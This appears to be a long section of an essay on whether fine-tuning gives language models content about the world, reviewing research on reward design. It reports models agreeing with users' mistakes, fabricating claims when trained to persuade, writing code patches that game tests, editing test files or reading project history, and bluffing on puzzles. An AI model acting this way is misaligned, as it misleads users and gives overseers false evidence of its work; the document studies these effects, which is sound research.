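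This seems right about helpfulness as a norm, but raters seldom see whether the advice works. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic collected the well-known HH-RLHF preference data. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. A rater pretending to have wax on a tablecloth can judge only how helpful the advice sounds. She could look up the capital of Australia in a few seconds, but to test the advice she would have to drip wax on a cloth and try to remove it. Rewards for helpfulness may therefore be less closely tied to their success conditions than rewards for accuracy, even though both norms involve the world.

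Even when raters judge helpfulness perfectly, it can also conflict with accuracy. A student with a chemistry exam in the morning may be better off with the false picture of electrons circling a nucleus like planets than with an accurate account she can't follow. Someone who asks for a persuasive letter to a landlord doesn't want every weakness in his case spelled out. People also often want encouragement, but training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to agree with users' mistakes, according to a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

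Their own experiment shows how a friendly-sounding norm can have this effect. They had a Claude model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning agreement. The supportiveness instructions reward answers that "validate" the user's views, and those for social harmony reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that followed these instructions and another with a judge that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favor the values wrongly agreed with users on 39.9 percent of test prompts, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposite values and 37.9 percent for training with a neutral judge. Favoring the value led to more wrongful agreement than favoring its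 opposite for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points.

These effects are small, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to favor agreement. With 20 values picked at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. So a norm that looks harmless can reward agreement with mistakes, but many norms don't.

Rewards for helpfulness presumably also favor states that track what users want, what they already know and how they will react. Because these states would be about something outside language, they would support the general claim that fine-tuning can give a text-only model content about the world, but they would not show that the model has a state about Canberra.

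### Agreeing with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user's stated view even though that view is wrong. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. This is a problem both for the view that the reward selects for truth and for the view that it selects for what raters believe, since a rater may know that an answer is false and still prefer it.

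Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often raters prefer the more agreeable answer in three sets of human preference data. They used an AI grader to assess whether the user's claim was sound and how far each answer agreed with it. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of human labels 92 percent of the time. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

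Much of that agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. When the user had made an unsound claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters favored the less agreeable one by 2.3. A Chatbot Arena voter may well be the person who made the unsound claim. So how far approval departs from truth depends a great deal on who is rating and what they think they have been asked.

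Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined labels and did not train models on them, so these gaps don't show what a model would learn. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a small bias bigger. Suppose that a model agrees with a mistaken user with probability p, that all agreeing answers get the reward r₁, and that all correcting answers get r₀. In the ideal result of RLHF, the probability of agreeing becomes

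p · exp(r₁/β) / [p · exp(r₁/β) + (1 − p) · exp(r₀/β)]

where β is again the strength of the tie to the earlier model. If p is 30 percent and agreeing answers get a higher reward by an amount equal to β, the probability rises to 54 percent. If correcting answers get the higher reward by the same amount, it falls to 14 percent. A model that starts out nearly certain to correct the user, with p at 1 percent, rises only to 2.7 percent. Optimization can therefore strengthen either tendency, and it changes little where the model hardly ever agreed to begin with.

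The sign of the reward gap depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer to the other, as well as on how many comparisons agreement wins. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of pair. In nine of them, raters prefer agreement 60 percent of the time. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is ridiculous, and they prefer the correction 99 percent of the time. Agreement wins most comparisons, but a reward model fits the log-odds of the raters' preferences, and the average log-odds of preferring agreement are about −0.09. The model would therefore give corrections a slightly higher reward on average. A few strong preferences against ridiculous errors may outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

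Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that correct a user's mistake or to answers that agree with it. They took questions with known answers and either added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they generated more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less often on the rest.

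On most prompts, the reward favored the truth over the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that in the other cases the rater may know the user is wrong but find agreement kinder, or may share the misconception, as with Almaty. They also conjecture that the reward will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person is bound to share the user's views. A shared misconception favors a state that tracks the rater's beliefs instead of the truth, while kindness favors a state that tracks the user's opinion, whatever the rater believes.

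*Epistemic Traps* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model, which predicts sycophancy when preference labels favor agreement and the trained system represents what people want too simply. On a teleosemantic account, if training kept an internal state because it tracks the user's opinion, that state performs its function when the language model agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The state has not misrepresented anything, even though the answer is false.

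The same model may still have an accurate state about the capital. To agree with a mistaken user, it has to pick up the user's opinion from the prompt, but it doesn't have to lose its information about Australia. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models with and without a short profile of the user placed before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so part of the sycophancy depends on what the prompt reveals about the user rather than on what the model has stored about the subject.

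### Persuading the judge

An answer can also win approval by being convincing, even if it is wrong. Wen and colleagues showed earlier that RLHF can reward such answers. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) went further in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarding almost nothing but persuasion.

One experiment used records of criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model, using a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was the change in the juror's reported probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. When the juror began at 10 percent, one prosecutor model, Qwen3-4B, raised that probability by an average of 49 points at first and 86 points after 100 training steps. Over the same training, the number of made-up claims rose from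 about one per trial to more than six. The models also made up more claims when they later played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained on.

Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication, which may have been easier to learn.

The researchers then asked the models whether each made-up claim was a true fact about the case. Models from later in training accepted more of the false claims than models from earlier in training, and they did even worse when asked in the middle of their speech to the juror. This matters more for the question of content than the lying does, because a prosecutor that lies but knows what is in the evidence still has a state that tracks the evidence, even if it habitually ignores that state. Judging by their answers, these models had become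 worse at telling what was in the evidence. Training for approval can therefore weaken states that a reward for truth would have kept.

The juror was a model, and no developer would train a chatbot for general use with quite this reward, but people can be persuaded too. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an experiment in which people took an online quiz for a reward while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who had an incentive to persuade them, argued for a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it argued for right answers, which raised the quiz-takers' accuracy, or for wrong ones, which lowered it. If those quiz-takers had been raters, their approval would have depended on the argument rather than on whether the answer was right.

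### When approval selects for truth

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that developers select for truth by selecting for approval, just as breeders get fast horses by picking the ones that win races. The reply works as long as approval depends on truth, as winning depends on speed. If race judges started to favor gray horses, breeders who picked winners would get gray horses.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that the link between reward and accuracy broke during training, and they then largely restored it. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge read each solution eight times, voting each time on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes that said it was. The researchers knew the right answers but used them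 only to measure accuracy. At first, accuracy rose with reward. Then reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

In a second version, a critic read each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic was the same model in a different role, and its reward was the share of the votes the solver lost. With the critic, the judge's votes stayed tied to correctness for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and didn't fall afterward. The peak was 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the known answers. The difference in the peaks is small, but the sustained accuracy matters more because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

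A critic is not enough by itself. When Kenton and colleagues let the critic write without a length limit, it won almost every time because the judge was biased toward long critiques, so they had to limit it to 150 words. Math problems are also easier to argue about than most questions. A critic can point to the line where a solution goes wrong, but close reading doesn't reveal the mistake in "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

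Approval selects for truth on a subject if two conditions hold for the answers the model gives during training. Being true must make an answer more likely to win, and no other learnable feature, such as flattery or length, can win more often at the expense of truth. Raters' random mistakes don't prevent this, but mistakes they share do. Checking the raters once at the start is also not enough, because training changes the answers they see. Kenton's judge was reasonably good at telling right solutions from wrong ones until the model learned what the judge would miss. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's own example, the judges always rank answers by truth, which guarantees both conditions but would be hard for people reading thousands of increasingly polished answers.

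A plain question about the capital of Australia very probably meets both conditions. Most raters know the answer or can look it up, and eloquence would do little to raise the reward. But if the user has just said that she grew up in Australia and is fairly sure the capital is Sydney, "Canberra" may no longer earn the highest reward.

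## Rewards from fact-checkers, tests and tools

Developers now do much of their fine-tuning without asking people to rate individual answers. Instead, a program can check an answer against web pages, another model can grade it, a computer can run code that the model wrote, or a robot arm can succeed or fail at picking up a cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is weakest where the facts affect the reward only through a rater's beliefs and tastes, so it might be stronger without the rater, depending on what replaces her.

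Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the last step, updating the model's weights based on the rewards. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose three of four answers name Canberra and earn 1, while the fourth names Sydney and earns 0. The average is 0.75, so each "Canberra" gets +0.25 and "Sydney" gets −0.75. If all four earn the same reward, each gets 0 after the subtraction, so the reward doesn't make any of them more or less likely.

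### Checking answers against documents

Tian and colleagues (2023) used automatic fact-checking to choose preference pairs for DPO. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used it to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. They trained a small Llama model to write long answers to factual questions. A larger Llama model split each answer into claims, a program searched Google for evidence, and the larger model judged whether the evidence supported each claim. If F of the T claims were supported, the main part of the reward was F/(T + 1). This came to 0.9 for an answer with nine supported claims out of nine, and 0.6 for one with nine out of fourteen. On six sets of test questions, the average share of supported claims rose from 45.0 to 68.1 percent, and the average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0.

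This version also added a small bonus to the reward when a model judged the answer better than the untrained model's. Without some such bonus, true statements could get a high reward even if they weren't about the subject of the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work weren't readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

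Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward, which was 0 if a checking model found any contradiction between the answer and a set of web pages, and 1 otherwise. They applied it to Qwen3-8B, which had already gone through the usual fine-tuning. The share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9 to 37.5 percent. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. When made to guess the answers to obscure factual questions, the model got 20.2 percent right before this training and 20.6 percent after. So it had learned to leave out much of what it would have got wrong, and had learned few if any new facts.

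Under this kind of reward, the fact that Australia's parliament is in Canberra affects the weights through the people who write web pages, the search that finds the pages, and the model that compares them with the answer. A page may be out of date, the search may miss it, or the checking model may get the comparison wrong. A false claim that none of the pages contradicts also earns the full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues saved the pages before training began, so moving the parliament halfway through training would have made no difference. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that takes less computation. It does no searching during training and bases the reward on information the original model already had and could express.

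Checking against documents therefore replaces the rater's beliefs with those of the people who wrote the documents. This is often an improvement. A current encyclopedia would have corrected the raters in the example of the 1,000 comparisons, who all thought that Almaty was the capital of Kazakhstan. But the model probably saw the same web pages, or copies of them, in pre-training. If those pages contain a mistake, the reward reinforces what the model has already learned, which may not happen with a rater's mistake.

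### No credit for "I don't know"

A reward can depend entirely on the truth and still encourage a model to make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should always guess. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also examined ten popular tests of language models, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know".

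If a model has probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs k points, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)k

and its score for "I don't know" is 0. Answering is worthwhile when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a guessed birthday) | 0.003 | −0.995 | −8.973 |
| 60 percent | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
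| 95 percent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, even the guessed birthday scores better on average than "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90 percent likely. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions so that the model can take it into account.

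Their argument is mainly about how people test models, but the same thing happens when the score is the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained copies of the same model with two rewards. The two-way reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way reward gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, without access to documents, the averages over four sets of questions were:

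| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

GRPO helps explain the difference. If a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", the two-way reward gives them all −1, so it doesn't favor "I don't know" over a wrong answer. If the group also contains a right answer, the two-way reward makes "I don't know" less likely, along with the wrong answers. The three-way reward favors "I don't know" whenever the rest of the group is wrong.

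Developers can reward abstention too much. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which a model learns early in training to decline questions, before it has had a chance to find the right answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) recommends moderate rewards for abstaining. Most models seem to have the opposite problem, though. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3 percent of wrong answers from the models it tested came without any hedge.

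Both of the TruthRL rewards score a right answer higher than a wrong one, so both favor states that track the facts when the model has them. They differ when the model has no information. A made-up birthday, like an invented court case, can be false without any state misrepresenting the facts. The two-way reward leaves in place the habit of making things up, and may strengthen it. The three-way reward also favors a state that correlates with whether the model is likely to be right. If training keeps a state for that reason, the state is about the model's own reliability, that is, how its answers compare with the world.

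### Another model's judgment

Developers often use a second model as the judge because it is cheap and can grade almost anything. If the judge sees no documents, the facts can affect its verdict only through its own training. For example, people wrote about Canberra, pre-training adjusted the judge's weights to fit their text, and those weights now affect its verdict on another model's answer.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows that training a model on its own judgments can fail badly. A Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou kept its accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room for reasoning, and used the known answers only for monitoring. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, but accuracy stayed at about 20 percent.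 Other judges didn't help much. A panel of three models from different developers accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known ones, this inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly.

When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when Zhou simply told it to recompute the answer. The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share that are right is also smaller when the model being trained is usually right, because the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. With normal step-by-step reasoning, it was around 10 points rather than 74.

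A judge needs something to check factual answers against. Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained their model with a judge that rated the overall quality of answers without looking at documents, and the share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 percent. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

A judge model can connect another model's states to the world even if its own states are only about text. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature and earns a reward when the forecast matches a thermometer reading. The reward depends on the temperature, whether or not the thermometer represents anything. A judge model's verdicts can also depend on the facts, although less reliably. This answers the objection that a judge can't help if it has the same problem as the model it evaluates. The belief objection is harder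 to answer, because the judge got its information from what people wrote and so may share their mistakes, in addition to having its own bias toward plausible answers.

### Running the code

When a program checks a model's math answers against a correct answer key, the reward depends on mathematical truth, not on anyone's opinion. But whether an internal state that tracks such truths is about something outside language depends on what numbers are, so mathematics is not the best test of the argument.

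Code is a better example. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a common way of training models to repair software. Developers take a copy of a real project from before somebody fixed a bug, a description of the bug, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. The model edits the project, a computer runs the tests, and the result determines the reward.

Whether a program passes a test depends on what the program does. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds a term in a sequence of evenly spaced numbers. If the sequence starts at 1 and goes up by 2, the fifth term is 9, but a faulty version of the function returns 7. A test that checks for 9 will reject it, even if every programmer who reads the code thinks it looks fine. People's beliefs still matter, because somebody decided that the function should return 9, but they don't determine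 what it returns.

The same program can pass a test on one computer and fail it on another that has a different version of some library installed. So the reward depends on more than which words the model produced, even though a program is also a piece of text, as Cojocariu could object. The reward favors internal states about what programs do when they run, but not states about cities.

Bottman and Oblomkov also ran an experiment that separates the size of a reward from its connection to the facts. They trained a model on logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from certain facts and rules. The model could answer that it follows and earn a fixed reward without proving it, or answer that it doesn't and list everything that does, which earned a larger reward if a program accepted the list. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the first answer is a bluff. Before training, 77 percent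 of the model's lists were valid, and the researchers set the rewards so that an honest attempt earned, on average, 95 percent as much as a bluff.

In a second set of runs, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded lists at random, as often as the original model's lists had been valid, so the two rewards were equal on average at the start. In all four runs with the checker, honesty fell at first and then recovered, because the lists improved until honest answers earned more reward than bluffs. These runs ended with honest answers on 68 to 85 percent of such puzzles. In all four runs with the lottery, honesty collapsed, because better lists earned no extra reward. This supports the premise that training can depend on the facts and not just on how much reward the model gets. Even in models that had collapsed into bluffing on these puzzles, the researchers could still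 recover the truth from the internal states with a probe they had fitted before the training.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests can catch errors in a program, but a program that passes them may still be wrong. The programmer writes tests for the mistakes she can think of, and a model may make others.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude models to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, then ran each patch that passed alongside the correct fix. With Claude Sonnet 4, patches that behaved differently from the correct fix passed the tests in 22.4 percent of 49 tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8 percent. A more capable model can therefore exploit tests that are adequate for a weaker one.

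Rajan also examined patches that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding model. Of 873 patches, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the correct fix on a case the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, but a reviewing model classified 6.9 percent of the 873 as wrong fixes. One patch checked for the random numbers the test used and returned answers from a prepared table.

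This is the programming counterpart of pleasing a rater. If training repeatedly rewards such patches, it favors states that track what the test checks, and those states work perfectly even when the program is broken. A model can also learn to rely on a gap in a test because the gap leads to reward every time, like the raters' shared belief about Almaty and unlike an occasional misclick. In Rajan's sample, however, over 90% of rewarded patches were not clearly wrong, so a state that tracks how to fix the bug would usually have helped earn the reward too.

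Some exploits don't involve the program. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists problems its developers found while training coding agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools. Before the developers added defenses, agents read the project's history, where they could find the fix, at rates of 4.6 to 20.5 percent, and edited the test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4 percent. In 2.5 percent of cases, the grading program applied the correct fix, so the reward didn't depend on the agent's work.

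Developers can repair a faulty test when they notice it, much as an animal's later experience can correct a misleading taste. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, did this during training. They let the model keep the reward for each exploit, so that training wouldn't reward hiding it, but patched the environment so that the exploit would stop working. Exploitation fell from 36.9 to 0.06 percent over training as a whole. The model could solve 46.7 percent of unfamiliar tasks at least once in eight tries, compared with 21.7 percent without the repairs. How well a test measures the intended task therefore depends partly on whether someone keeps correcting the test as the model improves.

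### Acting on the world

A text-only model can also act if a program carries out what it writes. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a full disk. It writes commands, the computer runs them, and the reward is the amount of free space the computer then measures. If the agent deletes the wrong file, an error message may appear in its next prompt, and it can try something else. The model still reads and writes only text, but the outcome depends on the disk, and the agent's mistakes affect what it reads next. This meets much of Cojocariu's demand that a system's success depend on its own dealings with the world.

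The content would mostly concern files and disks, because the agent's success depends on them. An agent could in principle get similar feedback about capitals. If it sent an application to a ministry in Sydney and the application came back because the ministry was in Canberra, the returned application would correct the agent regardless of what any rater believed. But few training tasks are likely to depend on the location of a parliament.

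Robots have a more direct connection to physical objects, but attaching a robot to a language model isn't enough to give the model's states content about the world. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but the language model gets no further training on whether the steps succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot adds nothing to what the language model's states are about. They reach a different conclusion about systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, whose developers trained a single model to turn images and instructions into movements.

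In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These models train on images, language, and records of the robot's bodily states and actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training keeps at least some internal states because they help the system choose actions "that make the world come out a ...". For example, if a robot earns a reward for lifting a cup, the cup's position affects whether the gripper closes on it, and therefore affects the reward, without a person having to judge the result.

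How well this describes a given robot depends on its training. If the model learns by copying recorded movements, the loss measures how closely its movements match the recording, not whether the robot lifts the cup. Success then affects training only because people chose to record successful attempts. Rewarding the outcome itself is more direct, but someone still has to choose a way to measure it. If the reward is based on camera images that appear to show the robot holding the cup, the robot may also earn it by putting its gripper between the cup and the camera.

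Successful robots would answer the text objection for robots, but they wouldn't show that a text-only model can have states about the world, because a robot's model also takes in images and produces movements. The text-only agent is the more useful case for that claim.

### Which part has the content?

Tools also make it less clear where to look for content. A current agent may combine a language model with a search engine, a memory file and a program that runs code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use over time. They don't choose, but suggest that different parts might get their content from different histories.

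Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and an agent with fixed weights has to arrange a meeting with a minister in the capital. It searches the web, writes "capital: Kraków" in its memory file, and reads the note an hour later when it books a train. The language model may still have a state that associates Poland with Warsaw. If we consider only that state, the agent is wrong about Poland's capital, even though it books a train to the right city.

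One way to decide is by what training rewarded. If training reinforced the habit of writing such notes because they led to successful bookings, the notes could have the function of carrying information about the world. The agent writes the note and later uses it, so the note has both a producer and a consumer, as Millikan's theory requires. If the search engine's developers built it separately and the agent's training never changed it, any functions it has come from its own history.

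Training with a search engine could also reduce the language model's need for a state about Poland's capital. If the agent earns its reward by finding a reliable page and copying the city's name, training favors states that track which pages are reliable and which name appears on them. The agent as a whole might then name the capital correctly more often than a model without tools, even though fine-tuning did less to give the language model's own states the function of tracking the capital.

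## Does fine-tuning select internal states or change how they are read out?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires fine-tuning to act on a chatbot's internal states because of the information those states carry. But fine-tuning can also change the *readout*, the later processing that turns a state into an answer. Suppose a base model already has a state that tracks which city is Australia's capital, but answers "Sydney" because its later layers make little use of that state. Fine-tuning might get it to answer "Canberra" by changing only those later layers, making the model more accurate without changing the state.

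Many researchers think that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a format and style for its answers. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed this view in 2023 as the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes it more precise, in terms of how long a program has to be to get a given model to do a task well. For tasks such as translation and mathematical reasoning, a pre-trained model often needed a program of megabytes or even gigabytes to perform well. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. So the pre-trained model mostly had the abilities already, but they were hard to access.

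### Four ways to look inside

Researchers use four main methods to tell a change in a state from a change in its readout.

*Probing*, which means training a simple classifier on a model's internal states, can show that those states carry some information but not that the model uses it.

*Steering* means adding a vector to an internal state and observing how the answer changes. For example, researchers can subtract the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones, then add the difference while the model is judging a new statement. If the answer changes from "false" to "true", later layers respond to that difference. However, adding a large vector may produce a state that never occurs in normal use.

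*Activation patching* means copying an internal state from one run into another. The two runs can use different prompts, or the same prompt with a base model and its fine-tuned version. If the answer changes to match the run that supplied the state, the state carries the difference between the runs. That difference may have come from earlier words, though, so patching doesn't always show where it arose.

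*Model stitching* joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. This can work without any adjustment if both models come from the same base model. Stitching shows which layers' weights are enough to produce a difference between the models, but the hybrid sometimes performs better or worse than either.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) connects such experiments to philosophical conditions for representation. A successful probe is evidence that a state carries information. If removing that information makes the model worse at a task, that is evidence that the model uses it. If moving the state closer to the correct value makes the model better, that is evidence that the state had been misrepresenting something. These experiments don't show how the state got its role, so one also has to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

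### Who wrote this text?

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. In the main task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written each German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

For each text, Laubrock took the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". The AUC is the probability that this score is higher for a randomly chosen AI text than for a randomly chosen human one. The measure of sensitivity is then

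d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where z turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An AUC of 50 percent gives a d′ of 0, which is chance. An AUC of 76 percent gives 1, and one of 24 percent gives −1. A model that answers "human" every time can still have a high d′, as long as it leans towards "human" less strongly for AI texts. A negative d′ means that it ranks the texts the wrong way round, which no general bias towards one answer can explain.

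Probes could tell the texts apart, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. This means they put a pair of texts in the right order about 83, 97 and more than 99 percent of the time, respectively. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well or better, so the clues were not especially subtle. But the models' own answers were often near or below chance, and post-training made them worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change in d′ was −0.34 (95 percent confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). For a model that started at chance, a drop of that size would reduce the AUC from 50 to about 40 percent. The effect depended on the prompt's wording, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings that Laubrock tried.

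The information was still there after post-training. A probe trained on a base model's states for the words of a text worked almost as well on the post-trained model. Probes transferred much less well at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. There, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in d′ on average in the upper third of the network. So post-training had mostly changed how the models used the text to produce an answer.

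Fine-tuning may have changed more than the last few layers. In a model called Apertus, d′ on the textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. When Laubrock replaced the first 8 of the fine-tuned model's 32 layers with those of the base model, d′ rose to 0.59. The readout of a text apparently begins early in the network.

On a selected-effects account, the decline is probably a side effect, like the noise a heart makes. Laubrock searched the supervised fine-tuning data of two of the models and found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI had written something. If training never rewarded or penalized such judgments, it can't have given any state the function of guiding them.

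### Statements with "not" in them

The same study has a case more like the example of Australia's capital. The models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. There were 748 pairs of true and false statements, for which the highest possible d′ is 4.54.

| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Final model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
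| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Every base model had the information needed to judge the statements, but the answers of four of the six reflected it poorly. Post-training largely or completely fixed this. (The two Gemma base models seldom answered "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable.) Post-training made much less difference on affirmative statements about a wide range of facts. On these, the OLMo 2 base model's answers already had a d′ of 1.79, not far below the probe's 2.15. Post-training seems to have helped when a model had information that its answers didn't reflect, and to have done little when the information was missing.

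In Laubrock's experiments, fine-tuning changed more than the readout. Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones. The direction that separated true from false simple statements seems to have tracked whether the city and country in a statement belong together, and ignored the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly. The truth could be recovered from the states both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changed what one prominent direction in them correlated with.

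Patching also gave different results for different models. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82 percent of the repair, even though all the later layers were the base model's. Fine-tuning had improved the state, and the base model's readout could use it. In the other three models tested this way, the same kind of copying produced at most 19 to 45 percent of the repair. More of their repair depended on other parts of the prompt, particularly the words after the statement. Fine-tuning can therefore lead two models to the same correct answers by changing mainly the state in one and mainly the readout in the other.

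### Two thousand labels

These comparisons can't show which part of the training caused the changes, so Laubrock also ran an experiment, training copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some copies were also trained on about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a German news article, with either correct or random labels.

| Texts in the test | d′ after correct labels | d′ after random labels |
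|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on everything except the chats, where they pushed accuracy below chance. To find out why, Laubrock trained a probe to tell AI from human news articles using the original base model's states, then applied it to the chats. The probe also tended to label AI chats as human and human chats as AI. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models that had seen correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of models that had seen random labels. The first correlation was still 0.63 after controlling for a classifier based on word frequencies. Correct labels had apparently made the answers follow information about news that was already in the base model's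 states.

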